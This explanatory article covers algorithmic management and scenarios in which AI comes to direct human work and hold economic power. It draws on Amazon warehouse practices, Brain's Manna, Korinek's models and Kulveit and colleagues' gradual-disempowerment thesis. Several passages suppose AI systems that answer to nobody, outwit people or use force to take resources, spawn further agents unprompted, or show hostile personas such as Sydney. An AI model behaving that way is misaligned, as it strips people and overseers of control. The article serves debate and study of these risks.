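# AI management of people and the loss of human control over the economy

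## What it means for AI to manage people

A managed-human economy is one in which AI systems make most decisions about people's work, income and support, and people have little power to change those decisions. The phrase is not an established term. No country has such an economy today, but parts of one exist: software already sets shifts, times tasks and identifies slow workers in warehouses, delivery vans and offices. Some writers on AI risk argue that if work and decisions continue to shift from people to machines, people could lose control over the economy as a whole. Others think that people could keep control, or that the real problem is employers rather than machines.

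### What a manager does, and what software can do of it

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. This definition is close to the one in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a six-country survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich states. An OECD policy brief lists fifteen uses of such tools. Four involve instructing workers, either by allocating schedules, activities or clients or by telling them how to do a task. Seven involve monitoring, for instance by tracking work speed, location, fatigue or the tone of a phone call. Four involve evaluating workers by setting targets, rewarding, sanctioning or keeping a leaderboard. The definition is broad enough to include a firm that lets a program draw up the rota, which partly explains why surveys find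 algorithmic management nearly everywhere.

An Amazon warehouse shift includes all three parts of the job, and two public bodies have described such shifts in detail. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, inspected Amazon's French sites in 2019. The majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee (health, education, labour and pensions) interviewed Amazon workers in 2023 and early 2024. The account below combines their descriptions, so no single worker had exactly the shift it describes.

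*Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary on the French case, describes how workers clock in, go to a task such as storing, picking or packing, and get their instructions from a handheld scanner that identifies them. At a packing station near St. Louis, Missouri, orders came up on a screen. A former packer there told the Senate staff about a card that broke the job into steps and gave a time in seconds for each: tape the box, fetch the order, scan every item, wrap, close, label. The whole sequence had to take 37 seconds, whether the box held one item or thirty.

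Monitoring workers requires almost nothing beyond the same equipment, because every scan leaves a record. The Senate staff saw workstation timers that restarted at each scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over the whole shift, and time spent stretching or in the restroom counted towards the average. In the French warehouses, the system recorded "idle time" when a worker went more than ten minutes without a scan, and supervisors saw it as a blue bar on their dashboards.

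Workers are then evaluated using the stored data. In its American warehouses, Amazon compares each worker's weekly speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest five percent may face discipline. In France, workers received a letter if they had too much idle time or if their performance fell by more than ten percent from one week to the next. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas and seldom dismisses people under the American scheme. The Senate report, which comes from one party's staff and relies heavily on workers' own accounts, calls the denial of quotas a word game. It also cites company documents. According to one, the system logged 48 minutes of unexplained idle time for an employee on 22 December 2023. The employee said they had spent the time on several trips to the restroom. A manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

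### Advice, sign-off and deciding alone

Software counted those 48 minutes, but a person decided how many to forgive. The division of work between software and people can vary. A tool may only advise, giving a manager figures or a suggestion to use in making the decision. A system may instead make the decision itself, subject to a person's approval before it takes effect. Or an AI agent may decide and act without approval.

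An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a bank card. A rota program is not an agent, but an agent with the goal of keeping a shop staffed could write the job advertisement, read the applications, choose someone and send out the shifts. News stories said that an AI had "fired" a shop worker in San Francisco in August 2026. The agent recommended the dismissal, but *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that humans reviewed it and carried it out, so the agent was not fully autonomous.

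Human sign-off limits an AI system only to the extent that the person is free to say no. Low-level Amazon managers told Senate HELP Committee staff that an internal program listed the audits they had to complete each day, that these audits targeted the slowest workers, and that their superiors confronted or marked down managers who skipped them. A manager in that position is also under algorithmic management. If someone approves every recommendation because refusing takes time and invites questions, the system is in practice deciding alone. It also becomes hard to know whom to blame. In the OECD survey, the concern that managers using these tools reported most often was unclear accountability for wrong decisions.

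A related term, AI-directed labour, means physical work that people do on step-by-step instructions from an AI system. The work of Amazon's delivery drivers is close to this. *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026), an opinion piece that sides with the drivers, describes a phone app that gives them each parcel's destination and the order of the stops, while a windshield camera records how they comply. Whether this counts as AI-directed labour depends on whether AI or a simpler program works out the steps, and the drivers may not be able to tell which. The idea matters because an AI system with no body could still get boxes moved and walls built if it could pay people to do it.

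### Having a say is different from being well off

Human sovereignty means people's power to set the goals of their economy and institutions, to refuse orders, and to replace whoever makes the decisions. It is separate from welfare, which is how well people live. A family might have a comfortable flat, good doctors and a generous monthly payment from a fund that an AI system administers, yet be unable to find out how the system sets the payment, appeal against a cut, or vote for a different administrator. Such a family would have high welfare but almost no sovereignty. A poor village that runs its own affairs has sovereignty despite its low welfare.

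Political philosophers call the family's position domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with one's choices at will and need not answer for it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive the idea in the 1990s, gives the example of a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave can act only with the master's permission.

By this standard, close supervision is not always domination, because the supervisor may have to answer to somebody. In the French case, CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) announced a fine of €32 million against Amazon's French logistics company, partly because the regulator judged three of the scanner indicators unlawful. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the judges accepted the three indicators but upheld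 the objection to keeping every worker's detailed data for 31 days. Workers may reasonably dislike that result, but a regulator and a court that do not answer to Amazon made the company justify its system and pay a fine.

The literature calls the large-scale loss of this kind of power disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a condition in which humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and distinguishes two degrees. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because growth and household comfort could both look excellent while it happened.

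These arguments often cite the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% of US GDP and say it has been roughly stable for over a century. The labour share measures how far people's income depends on somebody needing their work. It does not measure sovereignty, because a country could in principle have a labour share near zero and citizens who own everything and vote on how to run it. Whether such an arrangement could last is one of the main points in dispute.

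### Owning a firm that someone else runs

Ownership would protect people only if owners could decide things, so it helps to distinguish title, the legal right to an asset, from control, the practical power to decide what is done with it. The American scholars Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued as early as 1932 that shareholders in large corporations had kept title but largely lost control to salaried managers.

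Suppose a retired dentist owns every share in a small parcel company, and an AI agent sets the prices, chooses the suppliers, hires the drivers and negotiates the lease. This is an AI-run firm, a business in which AI agents make the operating decisions, whoever legally owns it. The dentist has control if the agent stops undercutting a neighbour's firm when she tells it to, or if she can switch to another agent or a human manager without wrecking the business. She has little control if the agent makes thousands of decisions a day for reasons she cannot follow, no human could take over, and every rival uses a similar agent, so that any firm that slows down to consult its owner loses customers. In that case she still collects the dividends and has the legal right to overrule the agent, but she would lose the company if she exercised that right.

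Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to become general, because AI labour would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee, and firms that insisted on close oversight would fall behind. Their claim is a forecast rather than a finding. The dentist's case at least shows the need to check whether owners can still change the goal, refuse a decision and replace the decision-maker without consequences they couldn't bear.

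### Who would be in charge

People who warn about AI managing humans often have different ideas of who would be in charge. In one version, it is employers, who use AI to monitor workers more closely and demand more of them. The employer is still an identifiable company that workers can bargain with, sue or leave. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) address this version in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. They want employers to remain responsible even when an outside vendor supplies the software.

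In another version, humans remain in charge, but only the few who own the AI. If most firms rent their AI managers, clerks and planners from a handful of companies, ordinary employers become something like tenants of those companies, and moving from one employer to another changes little for workers.

In the last version, AI systems answer to nobody. This could happen without anyone planning it. Owners still legally own their businesses but lose control of them, as the dentist did, and officials come to rely on systems they can neither check nor do without. Kulveit and colleagues say that debate has often focused on power gathering in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to take seriously the possibility that much of that power could pass to the AI systems themselves.

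One version can gradually become another, and a packer with a 37-second limit might not notice the change. The remedies differ a great deal, though. A union contract restrains an employer, but it does much less against a company that supplies every employer in the country, and it is not obvious what it would do against a system that no one controls.

### From the stopwatch to the app

Rule by employers is the oldest of these worries and predates computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911, wanted a planning office to decide how work was done, rather than the workers themselves. Assistants timed the motions of a job with a stopwatch, and the office then wrote out what each worker should do, how to do it and how long to take. Taylor claimed that this raised the pig iron one man loaded in a day at Bethlehem Steel from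 about 12.5 tons to 47, but historians have since challenged his account in detail. The card at the St. Louis packing station descends directly from Taylor's instruction cards.

Taylor's method was expensive because a clerk with a stopwatch can watch only a few people at once. The moving assembly line partly solved this by setting the pace mechanically, and call-centre software later logged every operator's calls. In the 2010s, ride-hailing and delivery platforms had very large numbers of drivers and no foremen, so a phone app did all the supervision. It offered drivers work, tracked their location and used customer ratings to help decide who could stay. By 2015, researchers studying Uber and Lyft drivers were calling this "algorithmic management".

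The practice has since spread well beyond platforms. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of the small and mid-sized EU companies questioned already used AI or algorithmic management. They note that the EU's most specific safeguards, in its Platform Work Directive, cover only platform work. Taylor's planning office of 1911 consisted of people who worked for the owners, and most of today's software still serves human managers. An AI agent that could do the planning office's job, and then the managers' job, would be new.

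### Where the disagreement lies

Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they needed people's labour and minds, and that people who are no longer needed will eventually lose control. Others think people can keep control without being needed in that way, through shares in the new wealth, votes, or work that customers still want a human to do. Aloisi and De Stefano regard what happens to the jobs people keep as the more immediate issue for millions of workers. Some also doubt whether people would gradually lose control at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The debate rests on a question of values that no survey will settle, namely whether a person needs an economic role in order to matter.

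Evidence can help answer much of the rest. Workers under algorithmic management may have lost discretion and bargaining power, or they may be doing the same job with more precise monitoring. AI systems may or may not be able to hire people, pay them and hold on to money without undisclosed human help. Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil or other sources that depend little on their citizens' work, and their record bears on whether a state that does not need its people still listens to them. Many people already live without paid work, including pensioners, lottery winners and the long-term unemployed. If they do badly, it matters whether the reason is a lack of work, money or influence over decisions.

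## Scenarios in which AI directs work and accumulates wealth

Nobody can observe an economy in which AI manages people, so people who discuss one have relied on a story, a research note, some economic models and a blog post. The oldest and most detailed of these is the story, Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), in which an American fast-food chain called Burger-G buys software to replace its restaurant managers. The software, Manna, runs on an ordinary PC in a back corner. It takes data from the cash registers, the time clock and the help buttons that customers press to report a dirty toilet or a full bin. It then gives employees instructions over headsets, one small step at a time. A worker whose next job is the restroom is told to put the warning cone outside the door, says "OK", and hears the next instruction, until the room is clean. Manna then sends a colleague to inspect it.

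The narrator, who is 15 and works there when the system arrives, finds it creepy for about a day and then rather restful, since Manna never shouts and he can stop thinking. Worker performance nearly doubles, and by 2012, two years after the first installation, Burger-G has cut more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, saving nearly $100 million a year. Brain made these numbers up, so they are not evidence, but the method resembles that of the instruction card at the packing station near St. Louis.

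### From the headset to the dormitory

Other chains install Manna because they cannot compete without it, and Brain gives each version more powers. It starts calling staff in to work by phone, then firing them, then taking bids from contractors and choosing one in under ten seconds. Workers' position worsens when the Manna systems in different companies start exchanging performance records. Someone who hated the headset could previously look for another job, but now a few late arrivals count against them everywhere. A worker who too often refuses to come in at ten minutes' notice is fired and blacklisted. Manna pays everyone it manages the minimum wage, because every other job they could get pays the same, and it has no procedure for asking for a raise. By this stage it manages about half of all American workers.

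Those jobs last until robots can see. In the story, a chip company releases an $8,000 vision module, and Burger-G starts giving robots the instructions it used to give people. The government, which has replaced welfare cheques with housing and canteen meals because they are cheaper, moves the unemployed into windowless dormitories made of a clay foam called terrafoam. The narrator, by now a school administrator, loses his job. A robot asks whether he has other work, somebody to stay with, or any other means of support, although it already has the answers. It then assigns him a room and tells him to board a bus. Brain describes the food there as acceptable and the robots as polite, but two robots stop anyone who walks too far from the building. They give an excuse, such as construction work or a rabid dog, and sedate anyone who keeps going. Elections still take place, between candidates whom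 the rich support.

The second half of the story describes a better society with much the same technology. Its founder raises a trillion dollars by selling a billion shares at $1,000 each, and lets each person use only one. He spends part of the money on land in the Australian outback and on mines and factories around the world, and he builds automated factories in Australia. Every resident gets 1,000 credits a week to spend on whatever the robots make. Most housing costs 100 to 500 credits a week, and food and clothing cost next to nothing, so nobody needs a job. The narrator gets in because his father bought two shares years earlier.

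In a review of the book, the basic-income advocate Karl Widerquist (2014) took it as a reason to give everyone an unconditional income. But income explains only part of the difference between the Australians and the terrafoam residents, who also live at public expense without working. The terrafoam residents have no money to spend as they like, no permission to leave, and no influence over the rules. The Australians choose what to buy and help make the rules, yet machines have more physical power over them than Manna ever had over a burger cook. An implant in each Australian's spine records everything that person senses. Robot referees watch the recordings live and can cut the link between brain and muscles if someone seems about to swing a bat at another person. One Australian assures the narrator that no one could hijack the implants, because the implants judge whatever they learn by a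 strict moral code. If so, the Australians might also find the implants hard to overrule, and the story never shows them trying.

### People as the hands of an AI system

Something close to the headset also appears in *The Industrial Explosion*, a forecast by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. The paper considers a period in which AI can do most thinking work but good robots are still scarce, so human bodies would be the best available means of doing physical work. It calls this stage AI-directed human labour.

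Davidson and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI direction of human workers would raise output. Workers could wear sensors, such as a phone with a camera and microphone, so that an AI system could watch them work and advise them. The pooled data could also show how to improve the running of whole factories and industries. Finally, AI could track many people on a complicated project and change the plan as events unfold. If a window delivery to a building site were late, for example, the system could send the glaziers elsewhere that morning and move the plasterers into rooms that are already dry. Davidson and Hadshar expect all this before automated factories because it requires better software and cheap sensors but no new machinery. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill still described it as the first phase of industrial growth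 under AI.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply factors of about 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations, and 2 for additional manual workers, mostly people whose office jobs AI has taken over. The product is 12, which they round to 10. They describe their work as a rough research note, and some of the factors are much better supported by evidence than others.

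The factor for individual workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, workers one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average, which implies 1.6 times for a worker three standard deviations above it. A similar study implies 1.9 times. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is three standard deviations above the mean. So a factor of 2 requires live instructions to make the average worker slightly more productive than the best person in a large factory. Instructions can teach a better sequence of movements or warn of a mistake, but they can't give a worker stamina or a healthy back. A warehouse that already times every scan has presumably also achieved part of the gain.

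The evidence for organisations is the productivity gap between average and top firms. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive, depending on the study, so a factor of 3 is towards the high end. Good management, which AI could spread, explains some of this gap. So do newer machines, a better location and the power to charge higher prices, which a better plan would not provide. Davidson and Hadshar allow for equipment by using two standard deviations here instead of three. Top firms also tend to employ strong workers, so multiplying the two factors counts part of the same advantage twice.

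No study supports the assumed doubling of the manual workforce. Even if enough people switched to manual work, they would need tools and machines. In a textbook model where two-thirds of income goes to labour, twice as many workers with the same equipment produce only about 1.6 times as much.

The low values give 1.6 × 1.7 × 1.6, or a little over 4, and the high values give 1.9 × 3.7 × 2, or about 14. A tenfold increase is therefore possible on the data Davidson and Hadshar cite, but this reading is optimistic, and the double counting makes it more so. A fourfold increase would still be an enormous change. It would also take time, because more output generally needs more power and materials. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government data on what each industry buys from the others to model an all-out boom in robot building. He found that even then, electricity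 generation would take about four years to double.

### Why the stage would end, and what it might pay

Davidson and Hadshar expect the human body to limit the gains from AI-directed labour. People can only work so efficiently, and an economy can gain from better instructions only once. But factories can use robots to build more robots, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. Binder reaches a similar doubling time for the physical output of a fully automated economy, and calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of one $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. At that return, employers would replace people wherever a robot could do the job. The change would be gradual, with people keeping the tasks at which robots were relatively worst, until robots surpassed the best manual workers at everything. Davidson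 and Hadshar add that societies could decide not to go that far. Brain's story also moves from AI-directed workers to robots, with a cheap vision chip as the turning point.

Pay during this stage is harder to predict than it looks in *Manna*, where Brain's workers earn the minimum wage because unemployed people are waiting to replace them. Davidson and Hadshar think that wages for physical work might rise, since human hands would still be useful when human thinking no longer was, though former office workers rushing into manual jobs would push wages down. Pay might also become more equal if instructions made one worker as good as another. Binder thinks that a boom could plausibly draw more people into factories while it lasted. A welder might then earn more than she ever had while deciding nothing about how she welds. Davidson and Hadshar do not recommend any of this, and they note that people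 could lose some of their freedom in exchange for the extra output.

### Machines as economic agents

As long as AI systems need people for physical work, some of the income from production has to go to people as wages. Other scenarios concern who gets the income once that need ends. Economists normally treat people as agents, who work and consume, and machines as objects, which people own. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) proposed treating them alike. In his model, both absorb resources (food for a person, electricity for a data centre) and supply work, and the number of each rises or falls with the resources it absorbs. He calls machines that fit this description artificially intelligent agents. They need not be conscious, just as a computer virus can use up a computer's memory without being conscious.

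The simplest version of the model has one good and a fixed supply of a scarce resource, such as land or energy. People and machines can do the same work, but at different speeds, and each need a certain amount of upkeep to keep their numbers steady. People gain from having machines when an extra machine adds more to output than its upkeep. Korinek writes this condition as (1 − α) × Am/sm > Ah/sh, where A is productivity, s is upkeep, m and h stand for machines and humans, and α is the share of income that goes to whoever owns the scarce resource. If α is one-third, a machine has to do more than one and a half times as much work per unit of upkeep as a person.

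Beyond that point, machines can support more people than could live without them, if people receive the income from the land. If machines receive it, the land supports machines instead. Korinek argues that such an economy would not collapse for lack of customers, because machines would buy the parts and power they need from each other.

In the model's best outcome for people, machines receive exactly their upkeep and people get everything else. Korinek points out that one could describe this equally well as people owning the machines or as the machines being free but having nothing beyond their upkeep. The resources go to the same places either way, so people's living standards depend on who receives the surplus, regardless of who legally owns the machines.

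Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists ways machines could come to command more resources. They might be more productive than people, or more patient and so save more, but they might also go outside the rules of the market by outwitting people or using force. Korinek finds that if machine productivity keeps growing, human earnings and the human population eventually fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: machines acquire no property rights and people keep the surplus, machines have no use for the scarce resources needed to produce human necessities, or human work remains essential to something machines need.

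Korinek suggests that large technology companies are an early case because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves, accumulate wealth, and give their shareholders very limited control rights. An article from the Darden School of Business, where Korinek taught, illustrates this with the $20 billion that such companies spent on server farms in 2018. But shareholders may want this spending, and those who disagree can sell their shares. Korinek also cites expensive land in Silicon Valley and a fall in labour's share of income as consistent with his account. Both have other possible explanations, and Kulveit and colleagues regard the US labour share as roughly stable over the long run.

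### An economy with no customers

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) imagines an economy in which machines trade only with one another. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander replaces these people one at a time, always for a sound commercial reason. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the company, and an automated fund owns it. The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other companies of the same kind. Production and trade continue to grow, but no one benefits from them.

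Alexander himself raises the main objection, that every chain of ownership ought to end with a human being, because people found the first companies to sell things to people and later companies sell to those. Two companies could form a closed loop, one turning mining robots into steel and the other turning steel into mining robots, but no investor has a reason to pay for that, so it would have to happen by accident. He mentions two pricing algorithms that accidentally pushed a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also worries about very long chains. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a consumer and each serves the next one slightly wrongly, the mine may be serving nobody. As a rough illustration, a loss of 1% at each link would leave about 37% of what the consumer wanted.

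*An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey by Hadfield and Koh (2025), describes a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and if buyers can't reliably tell which ones do, prices no longer guide resources to where people want them. In the model, resources can drift towards a machine economy without anyone intending it.

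Having human shareholders at the end of every chain might not be enough to keep the economy under human control. Alexander expects that a highly intelligent program told to maximise shareholder value would look for loopholes in a ban on paving over the Amazon, as companies do now, but more successfully. Regulators would also struggle with a ride-hailing service that existed only as code, with no office or executives. However, he doesn't think the future will look like his scenario, because he expects superintelligent AI to change the world from inside a laboratory before a whole economy could form around it.

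### How long until AI-run firms hold half the wealth?

A numerical example illustrates Korinek's remark about patience. Suppose people hold 95% of all wealth, AI-run firms with no human owners hold 5%, and both earn the same return. Each year, people spend any wages they earn plus 4% of their wealth, while the firms reinvest everything. The firms' share of total wealth therefore grows. The 5% starting share is far above anything that exists today. Binder compares watching current AI agents run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

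People begin with 19 times as much wealth as the AI-run firms, but their wealth grows four percentage points a year more slowly. With continuous growth, the ratio after t years is 19 × e^(−0.04t), which falls to 1 when t = ln 19 ÷ 0.04, or about 74 years. The rate of return does not affect this result because both sides earn the same rate. If AI-run capital instead earns 10 points more, the gap in growth rates is 14 points a year and the two sides hold equal wealth after about 21 years.

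| Share of wealth held by AI-run firms | At the start | After 10 years | After 21 years | After 42 years | After 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal returns | 5% | 7% | 11% | 22% | 50% |
| AI-run capital earns 10 points more | 5% | 18% | 50% | 95% | over 99% |

With a 5% return, people's wealth in this example grows by 1% a year and has roughly doubled by the time the firms, earning the same return, catch up. People are disempowered relative to the firms even as they grow richer, so household accounts alone would not reveal it.

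The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If people spent 2% instead of 4%, the 74 years would become 147. If the firms paid 4% of their wealth each year in taxes or dividends, the shares would stay constant if returns were equal. The ten-point advantage is the weakest assumption, because after four decades AI-run firms would be nearly the whole economy, with hardly any competitors left to outperform, but the advantage might well last long enough to matter.

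Now suppose that people legally own all the AI-run firms. People then own 100% of the wealth throughout, and each reinvested profit makes them richer. The same percentages now measure how much of people's property AI agents manage for them. How worrying that is depends on how much control the owners have. If the retired dentist who owns the parcel company can order the agent to pay her a dividend, she can limit how much the firm reinvests. But if any firm that pays a dividend loses its customers to one that doesn't, she can't take money out without endangering the company.

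Ownership of wealth could also be very unequal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses companies run by AI, warns that under present arrangements the returns may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. In that case, statistics would still record the wealth as owned by people, even though most people would own almost none of it.

Firms with no owner, as in the original example, could plausibly arise. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) quotes Cowen's question of why anyone would own an AI system and pay tax on it when they could program it to serve them, give up ownership, and enjoy the service tax-free. AI agents can also create further agents without a person telling them to, which leaves it unclear who owns the new agents or their earnings. The paper argues that if such systems go untaxed, they will have an advantage over human workers and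 over AI systems whose owners pay tax, and their numbers will grow.

### Who decides on an ordinary day

A hypothetical hospital cleaner with a bad back has worked slowly for two weeks. The software cuts her hours, and she needs help with the rent. Who or what she would deal with depends on whether employers are in charge, a few owners of AI are in charge, or AI systems answer to nobody. The table is an illustration, not a forecast.

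| | Employers in charge | A few owners of AI in charge | AI systems answer to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns tasks | The hospital's software, which her supervisor can override | Software that nearly every hospital rents, with settings that only the supplier can change | AI agents for the hospital and the cleaning contractor, which settle the day's work between them |
| Sets pay | The hospital, within the law and any union contract | The hospital on paper, at a rate the supplier recommends to all its customers | The agents, by bidding against other agents |
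| Grants support | A benefits office, where officials use software | A public fund that relies on the AI companies for its money and its software | An automated fund that already has her bank records and job history |
| Hears appeals | A manager, then a court that can order the hospital to pay | The supplier's complaints desk, then a court whose government depends on the supplier | Another AI system, with an official who signs its decisions |

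If employers are in charge, she may well lose her appeal, but somebody at the hospital has to explain the decision, a court can reverse it, and she can apply to the hospital across town. If a few owners are in charge, her supervisor may sympathise but be unable to change the setting, and the other hospital rents the same software and receives the same record of her two slow weeks. The America in *Manna* mostly fits this second scenario. Its executives and politicians never wear headsets, and they benefit from the order that the robots protect.

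If the systems answer to nobody, the cleaner might get a courteous reply within seconds and perhaps a generous payment. But if she thinks the rule itself is wrong, the official who signs the decisions cannot change it. The government could legally switch the system off, but doing so would stop the whole city's wages, benefits and food deliveries. In the Australia Project, she would get her 1,000 credits however slowly she worked, and she could join the other residents in changing a rule she disliked. The robot referees would enforce whatever the residents agreed on.

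## The view that people who are not needed lose control

Some writers think the hospital cleaner's prospects depend less on who runs the hospital than on whether anyone still needs her to clean it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues stated this view most fully in January 2025. Kulveit gave his shortest version in a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He argues that civilisation serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to economies, states and cultures, and that it will probably stop serving them once human thinking is no longer useful.

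Kulveit and colleagues worry that the economy as a whole could stop giving people what they want even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues accept that engineers may achieve this, but they also apply the word to institutions. In their sense, an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, whether or not it is just.

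### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues cite a US labour share of about 60% and consumer spending of about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap because GDP can be measured by who earns the money or by who spends it, and most households spend what they earn at work. Together they show an economy in which people mostly make things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has that money because someone pays for her work.

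People steer the economy deliberately when they vote for a regulation, boycott a company or go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit control. They think implicit control matters more, which people have because institutions cannot run without them and so have to look after them. A government that wants tax revenue needs healthy workers who can read. An army needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Nobody has to organise implicit control, and every society so far has had it, so people may not notice how much they depend on it.

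AI would weaken implicit control directly by doing the work that people do now. Explicit control would then weaken too, because much of its force also depends on people's work. People without jobs can't halt production by striking, and a boycott by people with little money costs a company little. Votes are less directly affected, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But a government respects an election result partly because ignoring it could lead to strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers refusing orders, and AI could remove all three risks.

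Earlier machines left people with plenty to do because each took over a narrow task. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum was worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to learn both to do such tasks and to judge which ones are worth doing.

They add that AI systems may follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, gave the example of clickbait in 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in August 2025. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait and producers know what they are making, but a producer who makes something better loses the audience, and giving every producer an obedient AI system would not change that.

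### Four pressures to hand over the work

Even if the partners of an accountancy firm like their staff and would prefer to keep them, they face pressure to replace them, most obviously from competition. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays with a similar argument, describes a hypothetical new AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A firm that kept its juniors would lose clients to one that didn't.

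Drago and Laine expect most firms to stop hiring juniors first, then make layoffs when a bad quarter gives them a reason, and then replace each higher layer of staff as the systems improve. They are most speculative about the last stage, a company with no human staff. The partners, like the dentist who owns the parcel company, would come under pressure to let the system decide without them.

A firm can also copy a good AI system for the price of the computing power, while an accountant takes years to train and needs sleep. Investors therefore have reason to prefer companies that can grow by copying AI systems. Gaps in regulation widen the difference in cost. An employer has to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions and keep the office safe, but Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI systems faced few equivalent rules or costs.

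The remaining pressure could take effect before AI is good enough to do the job. Students who expect AI to take over auditing will study something else, and firms that expect this will stop training auditors. Ten years later, few people can check the AI's audits, and the firms have to rely on them.

Some of these pressures are easier to resist than others. A legislature could tax AI until it cost as much as a person, or pay to train auditors, but it could not make people as easy to copy as programs. A country that taxed AI heavily would also have to worry about competition from countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues think governments will face the same pressure in their own work, because a state that kept people in its ministries and army might fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

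### From a smaller share to too little

Relative disempowerment could feel like a boom, because wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 10%, total wages rise from 60 to 100, making workers two-thirds richer.

Absolute disempowerment could follow if machines bid against people for the things people need. Kulveit and colleagues mention land, energy and raw materials, and think suppliers might abandon human customers for more profitable AI ones. Suppose that housing, heat and food triple in price and that households spend all their wages on them. The 100 then buys what 33 used to buy, little more than half of what workers started with, even if entertainment becomes almost free. The example counts only wages, and income from shares or public payments could make up the loss for as long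 as people kept that income.

Duvenaud thinks the comfortable period could last a long time, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. In his scenario, the danger comes when a basic resource runs short. A small community living on an acre of land might then look "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds.

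### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may not protect people from a hostile economy, and an angry public may not correct the government, because the influence of one part of society on another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape both state policy and public attitudes.

Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI and spends part of the savings on lobbying against a tax on AI. The drivers lose their wages, and their union can no longer stop the lorries. The government then supports them with taxes on companies like the one that dismissed them. Their incomes may recover completely, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because state support repairs the economic loss but leaves people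 more exposed if the state stops responding to their demands.

The government might also need fewer people to enforce its decisions. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, which has limited what rulers attempt. If software could predict unrest and machines could break it up, that limit would weaken, and the public would be less able to revolt as a last resort.

Culture could then make the loss of control seem right. Kulveit and colleagues, who include beliefs and customs as well as art in culture, argue that ruinous ideas used to spread only so far because the communities that adopted them failed. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and did not last. If AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read, an idea could thrive without a healthy human community to sustain it. One such idea might be that humans are selfish to claim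 a large share of the world's resources.

The evidence for this cultural step is thin. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could draw similar behaviour from Meta's Llama 3.1. But AI companies noticed and usually adjusted their products to prevent such behaviour, so people were still deciding which personas lasted.

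### AI income as a kind of oil income

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. In their account, governments and companies look after people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government that lives on oil has much less financial reason to look after people, since better schools do not produce more oil. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly by their citizens the resource curse.

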